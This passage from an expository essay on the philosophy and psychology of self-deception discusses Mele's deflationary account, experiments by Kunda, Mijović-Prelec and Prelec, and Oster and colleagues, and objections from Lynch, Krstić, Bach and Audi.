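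Suppose Nora takes her behavior at face value. She will think there is an 80 percent chance that her heart is healthy if she holds on, and a 40 percent chance if she stops. Holding on is then worth 0.5 × (80 − 50) − 12 = 3, and stopping is worth 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5. She holds on and feels better about her heart. If her λ were below 0.3, the pain would outweigh the news and she would stop.

Now suppose Nora knows that anyone in her position would hold on, whatever the state of their heart. She learns nothing from holding on, so she still thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her heart is healthy. But only someone with a bad heart would fail to hold on, so stopping would reduce that chance to, say, 0. Holding on is then worth −12, and stopping is worth 0.5 × (0 − 50), or −25. She holds on again, with the same pain, but this time she gains no confidence.

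This second possibility is the most original part of the model. The student at the party may not be reassured when she says she will finish on time, but she would certainly believe herself if she said she would not, so she has to keep saying she will. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec compare this to life under a regime that demands correct opinions, where nobody can infer what people believe from the approved things they say. The possibility also offers an answer to the dynamic paradox, because a person who is aware of her motive can stop believing what she tells herself and still have a reason to say it.

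The model assumes a hidden belief, so it does not show that anyone has one. It divides the mind into two modules, an actor that chooses what to do and an interpreter that observes the choice and infers the motive behind it. According to the paper, the same equations would describe one person deceiving another. This leaves the model open to Mele's complaint about little people in the head, although the interpreter is very simple and has no wishes beyond judging correctly.

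The model was tested on 85 Princeton University students who knew no Korean. In the first phase, each student classified 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like", earning 2 cents whenever the answer matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a new order. They guessed whether each character would be male or female before it appeared, then classified it again once they saw it. They earned 2 cents for each correct guess and 2 cents for each correct classification, and received no feedback until the end.

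The guesses were pure chance, so a student would often guess "male" and then see a character that looked female. She could admit the guess was wrong, or she could decide that the character looked male after all. Deciding it looked male would not make the guess correct, and it would probably cost her money. If she thought there was a 30 percent chance the character was male, she would earn on average 1.2 cents by calling it male and 2 cents by calling it female.

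The experimenters varied the temptation by changing the terms of a $40 bonus. For some students, it went to the three who classified most accurately in the second phase. For the others, it went to the three who guessed most accurately, which gave them a stronger motive to believe that their guesses were right. The experimenters then counted the characters that each student reclassified in the second phase in agreement with her guess. To allow for plain inconsistency, they also counted those she reclassified against her guess.

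When the bonus rewarded classification, the students switched to agree with their guesses on 18.3 percent of trials and to disagree on 11.7 percent. When it rewarded guessing, the figures were 23.4 and 8.6 percent, so the gap rose from 6.6 points to 14.8. Analyzed individually, 53 percent of the students with the classification bonus showed a statistically significant bias toward confirming their guesses, compared with 73 percent of those with the guessing bonus. Thirty of the 85 students were strongly biased. These thirty had been the most accurate in the first phase, matching the earlier group on 66.2 percent of the characters, but fell to 62.8 percent in the second and lost their advantage.

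The students also rated their confidence in each classification. Those with a moderate bias became more confident after confirming a guess. Those with a strong bias did not, although they quickly confirmed about three out of four guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that the moderate group fooled themselves, and that the strongly biased group could tell that their success rate was implausibly high but still could not admit mistakes. On this view the two groups correspond to Nora's two situations. But Mijović-Prelec and Prelec inferred awareness from how often each student confirmed her guesses, rather than measuring it. A student who answered quickly and without confidence might have stopped trying.

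The bias was clearly larger when the guesses were worth more, so it was at least partly motivated. A tendency to stick with the last key pressed would not explain that difference. Mele could accept all of this. The result shows a hidden belief only if the student still believed her first classification when she saw the character the second time. But the characters were abstract shapes, she saw 100 of them, and students often changed their answers even when the change did not help them. She may have looked at an ambiguous character, hoped that it was male, and seen it as male. The paper's reply is that reinterpreting the evidence should take longer, so quick answers suggest that the students were suppressing evidence. But a student could suppress a first impression without keeping a contrary belief.

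### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Participants in laboratory studies rarely face anything worse than losing a few cents or having a cold arm. The stakes are much higher for people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. The child of a parent with the disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to take a blood test that shows whether they will develop it.

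Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. About every nine months, participants rated their chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100. A clinical investigator examined their movements and rated the signs of disease. Fewer than 10 percent took the test during the study, which lasted about ten years.

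Many untested participants were very optimistic. When the investigators were at least 99 percent confident that participants had the disease, those participants put the chance at 52 percent on average, and 11 percent of them said there was no chance that they carried the gene.

Their major decisions were even more optimistic than what they said. People who knew that they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who were certain that they did not, after adjusting for differences such as age. People who were unsure retired at the same rate as those who were certain that they did not have the gene, even when their symptoms indicated a chance of 90 percent or more. Other decisions, such as whether to have children, followed much the same pattern. So someone who reported a 50 percent chance of a fatal disease was planning as if the chance were zero.

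Ellen's conduct seems to reveal a doubt that she does not admit. These people expressed their doubt openly, but their plans did not reflect it. Only their avoidance of the test might suggest a hidden belief that they were ill. But people with the clearest signs were more likely to take the test, and we would expect the opposite if a hidden belief kept people away. Oster and colleagues estimate that as many as half of people at risk are eventually tested, often to confirm what they have already inferred from their symptoms.

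Oster and colleagues explain the results with an "optimal expectations" model from economics. People get pleasure or distress from thinking about the future, so an optimistic belief makes them happier now. But it also leads them to plan for a healthy life, which harms them later if they turn out to be ill. Until they take the test, they can choose how optimistic to be, though they must act on the belief they choose. After a positive result they no longer have that choice, so avoiding the test can be worthwhile even though it is free or nearly free. The test becomes more appealing as signs of illness accumulate, because planning for a healthy life becomes a more serious mistake. In this model people hold only one belief at a time, which is shaped by motivation and which they act on consistently. This is closer to Mele's view than to Gur and Sackeim's.

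The strongest rival explanation is that the disease itself can damage the parts of the brain that people use to recognize their own symptoms. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* (2013) reviews the evidence for this loss of awareness, which neurologists call anosognosia. If this explanation is right, some of the people with obvious signs could not see what the investigators saw, rather than protecting themselves from bad news, and the investigators did not tell them the ratings. Such damage is much less likely to explain the optimism of participants with no signs of the disease, but their optimism is also less surprising. A person with no symptoms might reasonably wait before changing her whole life because of a 50 percent risk.

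### Patients who deny their paralysis

The most direct answer to Mele's challenge also comes from anosognosia, in which some people whose left side is paralyzed after a stroke insist that they can move it. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2008 that some of them are real self-deceivers who meet the dual-belief requirement. In his view, they believe that the limb is healthy but also believe, or at least strongly suspect, that it is seriously impaired, which distresses them and helps cause the denial.

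The words "or at least strongly suspect" weaken Levy's answer to Mele, who already allows that a person can believe p and suspect not-p. Levy also has to show that these patients' denials are motivated. If brain damage alone prevents a patient from recognizing the paralysis, he is no more self-deceived than a person who cannot see a stain because she is color-blind. The philosopher José Eduardo Porcher instead thinks that when a person's behavior is deeply conflicted, with some of it supporting one belief and some supporting its opposite, we cannot accurately describe her as believing either.

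Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a different patient, whom Mijović-Prelec and other colleagues had studied in 1994. After a stroke on the right side of his brain, he seemed unaware of anything on his left. The researchers asked him whether a display contained a target and measured how long he took to answer. When the display was empty, he searched for a while and hesitantly said no. When there was a target on the left, he also said no, but much faster, about as fast as he detected targets on the right. The researchers infer from this speed that he had noticed the target, even though he said there was none, and knew that there was no point in searching further.

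This is better evidence than skin conductance, because the word and its timing belong to a single voluntary response. It still does not quite meet the challenge. Something in the patient's visual system registered the target and ended the search, but this does not show that he believed the target was there. Mele similarly says that people with blindsight, who think they are blind but can detect objects better than chance, may see without believing that they see. It is also unclear what motive the patient had for denying that there was a dot on a screen. Without a motive, he would not be a self-deceiver on Gur and Sackeim's definition even if he held both beliefs. So none of these studies provides convincing evidence of a person who meets all four of their conditions.

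### Strategy without awareness

In 2016 Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett argued that the evidence supports a kind of self-deception that accounts like Mele's leave out, in which unconscious processes are genuinely deceptive. They held that these processes are strategic, can adapt to changing circumstances, and require the person to retain the truth in some form. They also drew on psychological research to argue against philosophers and psychologists who think of the unconscious as rigid and unsophisticated. Ryan Doody replied that their evidence does not establish self-deception of this robust kind.

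The experiments above support Funkhouser and Barrett's claim that self-deception is flexible, since a fixed habit would not produce these results. The students in the cold water raised or lowered their tolerance depending on which change they had been led to hope for. In the experiment with Korean characters, the welcome answer could change from one trial to the next, and the students' judgments changed with it.

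These experiments provide much less support for the claim that the person retains the truth. A student in the cold water had to be sensitive to how her arm felt and to which result would be good news, but she did not have to retain the information that she was faking. Flexible behavior is common in people who are simply unaware of what they are doing, so Doody's doubt is hard to dismiss.

It is also unclear what use an unconscious true belief would be. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others, who might otherwise notice shifty eyes or sweaty palms. Mele points out that an unconscious true belief would not help with this. If Gur and Sackeim were right about their voice-recognition experiment, such a belief makes people sweat, so a person who had lost the true belief altogether would deceive others more convincingly.

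## Mele's account without intention or double belief, 1987 to the present

If a hidden true belief does so little for a self-deceiver, a theory may do better without it. Mele has defended such a theory since his book *Irrationality* (1987). He explains ordinary self-deception by motivated bias, the influence of people's desires on how they find, notice and interpret evidence. He calls his position deflationary because it does not posit hidden beliefs, inner agents or secret plans.

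Mele starts from the behavior that needs explaining and compares self-deception with addiction. Many people take addiction to be a disease by definition, but the disease model may turn out to explain addicts' behavior badly. If so, there would still be addicts, and we would understand them better. Mele argues that we could likewise discover that self-deceivers neither intend to deceive themselves nor believe both p and not-p, and they would still be self-deceivers.

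### Conditions that are enough

Sid often studies with his classmate Roz and is very fond of her. She turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Because he wants her to love him, he concludes that she is playing hard to get to make him keep pursuing her and prove his love. He comes to believe, falsely, that she loves him.

Mele thinks Sid is an ordinary self-deceiver. He finds it easier to say what is enough for self-deception than to define it, and he gave four conditions in his 1997 article and again in *Self-Deception Unmasked*. The last two conditions below are additions that Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, made after critics had called the four too weak. Let p be the claim that Roz loves Sid. Sid enters self-deception in acquiring the belief that p if:

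1. The belief is false.
2. Sid treats data that are, or seem, relevant to p in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal ("nondeviant") way.
4. The data Sid has at the time support not-p better than p.
5. Sid consciously believes at the time that there is a significant chance that not-p.
6. Sid reaches the belief by "reflective, critical reasoning", and he is wrong to think that he has directed this reasoning properly.

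The first condition follows from the meaning of "deceived", since nobody is deceived in believing a truth. If Roz secretly loved Sid, his reasoning would be just as biased. Mele allows that such a case might involve self-deception, but Sid would not be self-deceived in believing that she loves him.

Sid meets the second condition because his wish changes how he interprets Roz's behavior. Without it, he would easily see that her refusal and her boyfriend count against her loving him. The third condition excludes beliefs that biased thinking causes only by accident. Suppose Sid stops to reread one of Roz's messages for hidden encouragement, misses his bus, and on the walk home meets a friend who tells him as a joke that Roz adores him. His biased reading led to his belief, but only because it made him miss the bus. Mele admits that saying exactly which causal routes should count is a difficult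 technical task.

The fourth condition means that Sid believes against the weight of his own evidence, but Mele does not think every self-deceiver does this. Betty, another of his examples, works for a political candidate and has heard rumors that he is sexist. She hopes they are false, so she searches his voting record for signs of enlightened views and asks her colleagues on the campaign about him. He is in fact sexist, and she misses obvious evidence of it. The evidence she has collected may favor him, but Mele still calls her self-deceived, because her hope determined what she collected.

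Mele's original story does not mention Sid having any doubt, so we have to add one to meet the fifth condition. Perhaps Sid lies awake wondering whether Roz means what she says. This addition gives Mele a reply to critics who think that self-deceivers must feel conflict. The sixth condition answers Richard Holton, whose willfully ignorant person makes no mistake about herself, whereas Sid wrongly thinks he has weighed the evidence fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jordi Fernández worries that the sixth condition rules out people who never reflect on their reasons for believing things.

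Mele offers his conditions as jointly sufficient, so anyone who meets all of them is self-deceived, but people who don't meet them all may be self-deceived too. Similarly, being born in Paris to two French citizens is enough to make someone French, but plenty of French people were born elsewhere. Fernández's worry would be serious if Mele were saying what all self-deceivers have in common. Since he isn't, an unreflective self-deceiver is not a counterexample to his list, though someone who met every condition and was not self-deceived would be.

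The list also covers only people who acquire a belief, but someone can enter self-deception by keeping a belief that was once reasonable. In Mele's example, Sam has believed for years, on good evidence, that his wife Sally would never have an affair. Then she starts coming home late, and a friend reports seeing her at a theater and a lounge with a Mr. Jones. Sam reasons that if she were having an affair she would hide it, so her public outings with Jones show that she is innocent.

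Mele proposes an impartial-observer test for whether a belief is biased, which Lynch (2012) quotes in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*. In Sid's case, the observers are people who match him in ability but have no stake in the matter. They are given all the relevant data that were readily available to him while he was forming his belief, and they think about the matter at least as much as he did, and at least moderately hard. If those who conclude that Roz does not love him significantly outnumber those who conclude that she does, Sid's belief fails the test. Betty's belief also fails, because the test uses the data that were readily available to her, not just the data she had.

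Failing the test does not show that a wish was responsible. Sid might be bad at reading people and make the same mistake about a classmate who doesn't interest him. To rule this out, the observers would have to resemble Sid in every relevant way except the wish, which is hard to arrange in ordinary life.

### How a wish changes the evidence

Sid's mistake is what Mele calls positive misinterpretation, in which a person takes evidence against p as evidence for it. In negative misinterpretation, a person dismisses evidence against p. For example, a journal rejects Don's paper, and he hopes the decision was wrong. He reads the referees' comments and decides they misunderstood a crucial but complex point. A few weeks later he rereads everything in a more impartial mood and sees that the referees were right.

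Desire can also direct a person's attention. Beth is twelve, and her father has recently died. She likes looking at photographs of him being affectionate with her, and it hurts her to look at those of him with her brothers. She therefore spends her time on the first kind and comes to believe that she was his favorite, although the family albums amply show that he much preferred her brothers' company. Finally, desire can affect which evidence a person gathers, as it does with Betty.

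Beth's behavior is easy to understand, because pleasant memories are enjoyable to dwell on. Misreading a rejection letter is not enjoyable in itself, so Mele explains Don's and Sid's behavior by biases that operate even when people want nothing in particular. People testing a hypothesis tend to look for evidence that confirms it and to recognize such evidence more readily, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. They also give too much weight to vivid information and to whatever comes easily to mind. For example, people may think that far more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

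A wish can trigger these biases without any plan on the person's part. Because Sid wants Roz to love him, he is likely to ask himself whether she does, rather than whether she just likes having someone to study with. He then looks for signs that she loves him. The friendly moments stand out because he knows that they count in his favor, and he remembers them more easily later.

Mele solves the dynamic paradox by arguing that self-deceivers need not intend to deceive themselves, though he grants that they often act intentionally. Beth may deliberately linger over one photograph and turn the page on another, but she does it because the first comforts her and the second hurts, not to make herself believe that she was the favorite. Since she has no intention to deceive herself, she can't defeat it by discovering it. We could explain Ellen's ignored email in the same way. The subject line gives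 her a flash of dread, so she leaves the message alone, and as a result she stays confident.

Davidson thought that a self-deceiver must be aware that the evidence favors not-p, because otherwise she would have no reason to tamper with it. Mele replies that this makes self-deception too much like carrying out a plan. Evidence of a spouse's affair can threaten a person who has not judged that it outweighs the evidence of fidelity. Biases such as confirmation bias can also start without any such judgment.

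### The coffee drinkers

Mele's favorite evidence for motivated bias is an experiment that the psychologist Ziva Kunda published in 1987. As Mele describes it, 75 women and 86 men, all undergraduates, read an article claiming that caffeine put women at serious risk of fibrocystic disease, a breast condition whose advanced stages the article linked to breast cancer. They then rated how convinced they were on a scale from 1 to 6. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, and less convinced than men, whether the men drank a lot or a little.

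The design comes close to the impartial-observer test. Everyone read the same article, and only the women who drank three or more cups of coffee a day had reason to feel threatened. The men who drank as much presumably had similar opinions about caffeine but had nothing to fear from this disease. A woman who drinks a lot of coffee and has healthy breasts may have some evidence against the article that a man lacks. But if the women had doubted the article because of their own good health, they should have doubted a milder claim too. In another study, Kunda described the dangers of caffeine as relatively modest, and the women who drank a lot of coffee were no more skeptical than the others.

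The gap between the groups was small. Lynch reports that the threatened women averaged about 3 on Kunda's six-point scale, and everyone else about 3.5. Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken repeated the experiment in 1992, with only women and a nine-point scale. Women who drank two to seven cups of coffee a day averaged 5.6, and those who drank none averaged 6.72.

These differences are about half a point and just over one point. The middle of Kunda's scale is 3.5, so her unthreatened readers were on average undecided, and the threatened women were only a little more doubtful. In the replication, where the middle is 5, both groups leaned toward accepting the link. Neither result fits a case in which one group believes p and its impartial peers believe not-p. A few women may have rejected the article outright while the rest agreed with everyone else, but the published figures do not show this.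 The experiments are good evidence that wishes bias judgment and much weaker evidence that they can reverse a judgment, as Sid's wish does. Lynch concludes that self-deceivers may seldom convince themselves completely and that we should describe them by their degree of conviction.

Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, explains that Liberman and Chaiken also tried to find out how the coffee drinkers had reached their opinions. The article they gave the women contained four research reports, three supporting the link and one opposing it, all with deliberately planted methodological flaws. Afterwards they tested the women's memory of the reports and asked them to list the reports' strengths and weaknesses.

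The coffee drinkers attended equally to both kinds of report, so they were not protecting themselves by skimming the bad news, which would have left them remembering less of it. The women who drank no coffee found as many weaknesses in the reassuring report as in the threatening ones, while the coffee drinkers found significantly more in the threatening ones and fewer in the reassuring one. Unlike Ellen, who avoids bad news, the coffee drinkers read it carefully and argued with it.

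### The cost of being wrong

People do not believe everything they would like to believe. Plenty of people who buy lottery tickets badly want to win, but hardly any of them believe before the draw that they have won. Mele therefore needs to explain when a wish will bias belief. He draws on a theory of everyday hypothesis testing by the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman, which he accepts with qualifications.

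The main idea is that people test hypotheses so as to avoid the mistakes that would be worst for them. A person stops testing a hypothesis and believes it when her confidence in it reaches the acceptance threshold, and she stops and disbelieves it when her confidence that it is false reaches the rejection threshold. Each threshold depends mainly on how bad the corresponding mistake would be, compared with the time and effort of getting more information.

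We can turn this into a simple formula. Suppose a person keeps looking as long as the risk of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, is greater than the cost of looking further. She will then stop and believe a claim when her confidence in it reaches

Threshold = 1 − (cost of looking further ÷ cost of falsely believing the claim)

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain gourmet chocolate and wants it to be true that exploited farmers do not produce it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that looking into the matter further would take Josh 2 units of effort. If he wrongly believed that the chocolate was clean, he would lose only 5 units, as he sees it. If he wrongly believed that it was tainted, he would give up his greatest pleasure for nothing, a loss of 40 units. His threshold for believing the chocolate clean is 1 − 2/5, or 60 percent. His threshold for believing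 it tainted is 1 − 2/40, or 95 percent.

Josh starts out 50 percent confident that the chocolate is clean. He reads on the wrapper that the company treats its farmers fairly, and he thinks such a label is one and a half times as likely on clean chocolate as on tainted chocolate. His confidence rises to 60 percent, so he stops there and believes that the chocolate is clean.

In a second case, Josh has the same love of the chocolate and the same wish, but he works for an organization that promotes fair trade. Wrongly believing that his chocolate is clean would damage his credibility and violate what he sees as his duty, so his loss from this mistake is now 50. His threshold for believing the chocolate clean rises to 1 − 2/50, or 96 percent, while his threshold for believing it tainted stays at 95 percent. The label is no longer enough to convince him. He finds a newspaper investigation that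 he thinks is six times as likely to appear if the chocolate is tainted, and his confidence that it is clean falls to 20 percent. An inspector's report, five times as likely if the chocolate is tainted, lowers his confidence to just under 5 percent. He is now more than 95 percent confident that the chocolate is tainted, so he believes that it is. His wish is as strong as in the first case, but it has not biased his belief.

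Thresholds alone do not explain everything Mele wants to explain. The first Josh, like Betty, holds his belief because he stopped looking early, and the evidence he has favors it. Had he also found the newspaper investigation, his confidence that the chocolate was clean would have fallen to 20 percent, below every threshold for belief in the example. To go on believing against that evidence, he would have to misread the investigation, perhaps by dismissing it as a smear. Mele thinks that fear of a serious mistake can also cause such misreading. It can lead people to seek evidence for the safer belief, notice it more and interpret neutral data in its favor, without ever thinking of this as a way to avoid the mistake. He applies the same theory to people who deceive themselves into unwelcome beliefs, such as the jealous husband.

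### Why some wishes and not others

Bermúdez argues that we need an intention to explain why self-deception is selective, and this is also an objection to accounts like Mele's. People often strongly desire that p and have evidence they could easily twist, yet form no biased belief.

William Talbott's version of the argument can be illustrated with Don and his article. Before submitting it, Don wanted it to be ready because he had a backlog of other work. Suppose he wanted this as strongly as he later wanted the rejection to be a mistake, and that his evidence was equally mixed both times. He still spent another week looking for new objections and clarifying his prose. He deceived himself about the rejection but not about the draft. If a wish and mixed evidence were enough to cause the bias, he should have deceived himself both times or neither time. So, the argument goes, he must have unconsciously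 decided to deceive himself about the rejection.

Mele replies that this decision would need an explanation too. Something about the second occasion must have led Don to form the intention when he had not formed it on the first. That difference might have produced the bias directly, without an intention. Don may have strongly wanted not to submit an unfinished paper, which kept him critical of his draft. Once the journal had rejected it, he may not have cared much about the risk of wrongly blaming the referees.

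Bermúdez answers that self-deception need not follow even when one kind of error would be much worse than the other. That is true, and some of Mele's defenders accept it. They argue that nobody has a complete account of how beliefs form, so we should not expect a complete explanation of each case. Intentionalists have the same problem, because they cannot say why some intentions to acquire a belief succeed and others fail. Other philosophers add emotion to the explanation, arguing that the outcome also depends on how threatening a person finds the evidence, how ambiguous it is and how well she could cope with the truth.

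Mele's reply shows that an intention is not the only possible explanation of the difference, but it does not establish that the difference is explained by what people stand to lose from each mistake. We know what Don feared only because Mele tells us. With a real person, we might be tempted to infer the stakes from the belief she ended up with, and the theory would then fit any outcome. To test it, someone would have to measure the stakes before seeing what people come to believe.

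### Looking for good news

In most of these arguments one side holds that self-deceivers mean to deceive themselves, and the other emphasizes processes that a wish sets off. Lynch points out a possibility between the two, that a person can do something intentionally and thereby deceive herself without intending to. Mele's Beth is already an example of this, but Lynch thinks such actions are central to ordinary self-deception and that Mele gives mixed signals about them.

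Lynch's own example is a real case from Ireland, where in 2008 a court convicted Sharon Collins of conspiring to murder her partner, PJ Howard, and his two sons. She had hired a man through a website, and the evidence included emails, phone records and a money transfer. Howard refused to believe she was guilty. He defended her character in court, visited her in prison and paid private investigators to support her story for an appeal. Lynch thinks that a man who stakes his money and reputation on a claim believes it, and that we have no reason to suppose Howard secretly suspected the truth.

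Lynch asks how the desire that p produces a belief in such cases. A desire can cause something without making sense of it, as when wanting food makes a person salivate. It can also give a person a reason to act, as when wanting an apple leads him to shake the tree. Lynch thinks that the desire in self-deception works mainly in the second way:

1. A person who strongly wants p to be true meets evidence against it and is distressed.
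2. She becomes anxious to find something that would show the evidence to be wrong, because then she could rest assured that p.
3. She looks for flaws in the evidence, or for other considerations in favor of p. She does this intentionally, since people who search for something intend or hope to find it.
4. She is so eager to find good news that she neglects to check the good news she finds.

The first three steps are not suspicious, since anyone may look for problems with a piece of evidence. The bias comes from combining them with the fourth, which is an unintentional omission. She can therefore know what she is doing without knowing that it is one-sided. She is thinking about whether p is true and has no aim concerning her own beliefs. We can hold her responsible because she acts for a reason and fails to do something she could have done.

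Lynch uses this to unify Mele's separate processes. Don is looking for a reason to think the referees were wrong, and Sid for a reason to think Roz's refusals were not really refusals. Someone looking for evidence for p will notice and collect more of it than of evidence against p. Searching can also make evidence vivid, just as a lost object stands out to someone rummaging through a drawer for it.

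Lynch's main evidence is that Liberman and Chaiken's coffee drinkers found more flaws in the threatening reports. But this does not prove that they were looking harder for flaws. The experimenters asked every participant to list weaknesses, and a flaw in a frightening report may simply stand out more to a frightened reader. Frey's 1981 study, which Lynch also cites, is better evidence of a search, because people who thought they had done badly on an intelligence test preferred to read articles criticizing such tests. Lynch admits, though, that looking for welcome considerations can be as automatic as flicking through television channels.

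Ellen fits Lynch's account less well than Howard does. Howard looked for evidence that would clear Collins, but Ellen shows no interest in finding evidence about her grades. Lynch says that self-deceivers are one-sided because they neglect unwelcome considerations, not because they avoid them or refuse to look. Ellen does avoid them, and she rushes out of the classroom on purpose. Mele's comparison with Beth, who turns away from what hurts her, fits this behavior better.

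Lynch also rejects the theory of error costs as a general explanation, because a person can have much more to lose from one error than from the opposite error without deceiving himself. He imagines Frank, an engineer who demands very strong evidence before he will believe that an airplane is safe to fly. If Frank wrongly concludes that it is not yet safe, he has been too cautious, but he has hardly deceived himself. He may not believe that it is unsafe, and may only be working on that assumption, as a driver on a narrow road assumes that a car is coming around each blind bend.

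It is also unclear whether the costs of the two mistakes usually differ in the way the explanation requires. A woman who wrongly dismisses the danger of caffeine may fall seriously ill, which looks worse than giving up coffee for nothing. If she were guarding against the worse mistake, she should have been less skeptical than the other readers. Mele puts most weight on the distress that an unwelcome belief would cause, but Lynch objects that the belief would cause this distress even if it were true, so the distress is not a cost of being mistaken. Josh, too, would lose his chocolate whether or not he was right about the farmers, though the loss would be pointless only if his belief were false. These objections do not affect Mele's conditions, which require biased treatment of the data but leave open how the bias arises.

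### Whether Sid has merely made a mistake

Vladimir Krstić accepts that a person can deceive herself without intending to, but he argues in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* that Mele's account leaves out the deception. He thinks that Sid has only misled himself by mistake, just as the father who was wrong about the keys misled someone else by mistake. Sid's wish explains why he believes that Roz loves him, so the belief is no accident, but he mistakes a false belief for a true one because he has reasoned badly.

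Krstić separates accidents from mistakes with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Two people keep donkeys in the same field, and one decides to shoot his own. If his donkey moves as he fires and he hits the other, that is an accident. If he takes careful aim at the wrong donkey, he has made a mistake. Krstić classes Sid's case as a mistake, and says that misleading by accident or by mistake does not count as deception.

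His alternative relies on the function of behavior, which is roughly what natural selection, or some similar process such as cultural selection, has recently favored it for. Some female fireflies imitate the signals of another species, and when a male of that species comes down to mate they eat him. The female has no intention to mislead. But the signal brings her food by misleading males, and for that reason the behavior persists, so its function is to mislead. On Krstić's analysis, a person deceives herself about p when:

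1. She does something because of a desire, an emotion or an interest, or as part of a strategy that need not be conscious.
2. The function of doing it in that context is to mislead.
3. Because it has this function, she ends up misled about p.

Sid meets these conditions if the function of rationalizing away a refusal is to mislead. He may feel better for it without knowing why. Krstić says his view differs from the theory of error costs because the mechanism that sets a person's thresholds does not have the function of misleading her. If it leaves her with a false belief, she has only made a mistake.

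The best reply available to Mele is that a glance at the desk would have corrected the father, whereas Sid has already seen comparable evidence and his wish leads him to read it as supporting his view. Without the wish, he would not have made the mistake. We can therefore distinguish self-deception from innocent error by its cause, as Mele's side does according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, without saying that anything in Sid has the function of misleading him. Krstić objects that the wish explains why Sid holds the belief but not why it is false. But the belief is false because Roz does not love him, and no function of Sid's behavior explains that either.

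Krstić anticipates the reply that if Mele has explained Sid's condition, it does not matter whether we call it deception. He answers that chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and that this explanation covered many cases but was wrong. The comparison is unfair to Mele, because phlogiston does not exist, whereas Kunda's experiments suggest that motivated bias does. Krstić's own account also begins with a wish that leads Sid to misread Roz. The two sides disagree about whether that misreading also has the function of misleading him.

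It is hard to find out whether Sid's rationalizing has the function of misleading him. With the fireflies, we can see how misleading the males brings in food. For Sid, we would need evidence that people go on rationalizing because it misleads them, and that their false beliefs are not a side effect of, for example, a general habit of looking for explanations. Krstić treats it as fairly uncontroversial that rationalizations are designed to mislead, but he admits that other cases are unclear. A man who ignores signs that his wife married him for his money may be turning away from something unpleasant as an involuntary response to stress, which need not have the function of misleading him. The same doubt applies to Ellen when she ignores her teacher's email.

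## Avowal without belief, 1981 to the present

Someone who believes a claim has no obvious reason to avoid evidence about it. If Sid really thinks that Roz loves him, he can happily ask her friends how she feels. Ellen, however, says that she is doing well in biology but will not look at her results. Some of Mele's critics object that self-deceivers are typically like Ellen, and that we cannot explain such behavior by saying that the person simply believes the claim. Lynch lists Robert Audi, Kent Bach, Eric Funkhouser and Dana Nelkin among the philosophers who have raised this tension objection.

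Funkhouser distinguishes two kinds of tension. In behavioral tension, a person does some things that fit the belief that p and others that fit the belief that not-p. In cognitive tension, she feels uneasy and has recurring doubts. Van Leeuwen gives the example of a businesswoman who insists that her failing company is recovering but avoids her accountant. The problem is to explain how she knows to avoid the accountant if she does not believe at some level that the company is about to fail.

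Some philosophers hold that a self-deceived person believes both p and not-p, which brings back the static paradox. Others hold that she only seems to believe p. If she believes only not-p, there is no paradox and her avoidance is easy to understand, but these philosophers have to explain why she says p and appears to mean it.

### Keeping a thought out of mind

Bach proposed in 1981 that self-deception is mainly a matter of what a person avoids thinking. The view, which he restated in a 1997 commentary on Mele's article, depends on a distinction between thinking something and believing it. A thought is a brief event, although it can recur. A belief is a lasting set of dispositions to act, feel or think in certain ways in certain circumstances. People who believe that Frankfort is the capital of Kentucky will think of Frankfort if someone asks them for the capital. But a belief can guide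 people without coming to mind. A woman who believes that she never leaves her glasses in kitchen appliances will not look for them in the refrigerator, and she need not think about the refrigerator.

Bach's example of a self-deceiver is a man whose wife is unfaithful. Deep down the man may believe this, and the belief may lead him to ask her regularly where she has been. But whenever he is about to think that she is unfaithful, he explains the evidence away, turns his attention to something else, or fills his mind with memories of her affection. He may dismiss the idea as "crazy" or "impossible". Bach notes that everyone uses such labels to avoid considering every idea that occurs to them, but that the husband uses them in a biased way.

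The husband can deceive himself without believing that his wife is faithful, as long as he has the thoughts he would have if he believed it and keeps contrary thoughts from lasting. Bach agrees with Mele that the husband need not believe that she is unfaithful either, but thinks Mele leaves out the continuing effort. A husband who misread the evidence once and then had no tendency to think about the subject again would not be self-deceived in Bach's sense.

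This fits Ellen's avoidance well, since opening the email would bring to mind the thought she is trying not to have. It is a weaker reason to deny that self-deceivers believe p. A man who has locked his front door may believe it is locked and still be bothered all evening by the thought that it is open. Likewise, the husband in Bach's example could believe his wife is faithful and still have to keep driving away the thought that she is not. Mele's account also leaves room for continuing effort, because Beth can go back to her favorite photographs as often as she needs.

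### Sincere words and pretense

Audi has held since 1982 that a self-deceiver unconsciously knows, or at least believes, the unwelcome truth. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen retell his example of Ann, who is dying of cancer. She knows enough medicine to recognize what her long, steady decline means, but no one has told her that she is dying, and she has kept her doctor from giving her a prognosis. She talks about recovering and about long-term plans, but without full conviction, and she is often depressed or anxious afterward.

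In Audi's view, Ann unconsciously knows that she is dying but sincerely avows that she will recover. She is not lying, because she is not aware of believing the opposite, but she does not believe what she says either. Audi regards readiness to avow something sincerely as a main element of believing it, so Ann has part of the belief that she will recover but not all of it. He says one might almost call this "virtual belief".

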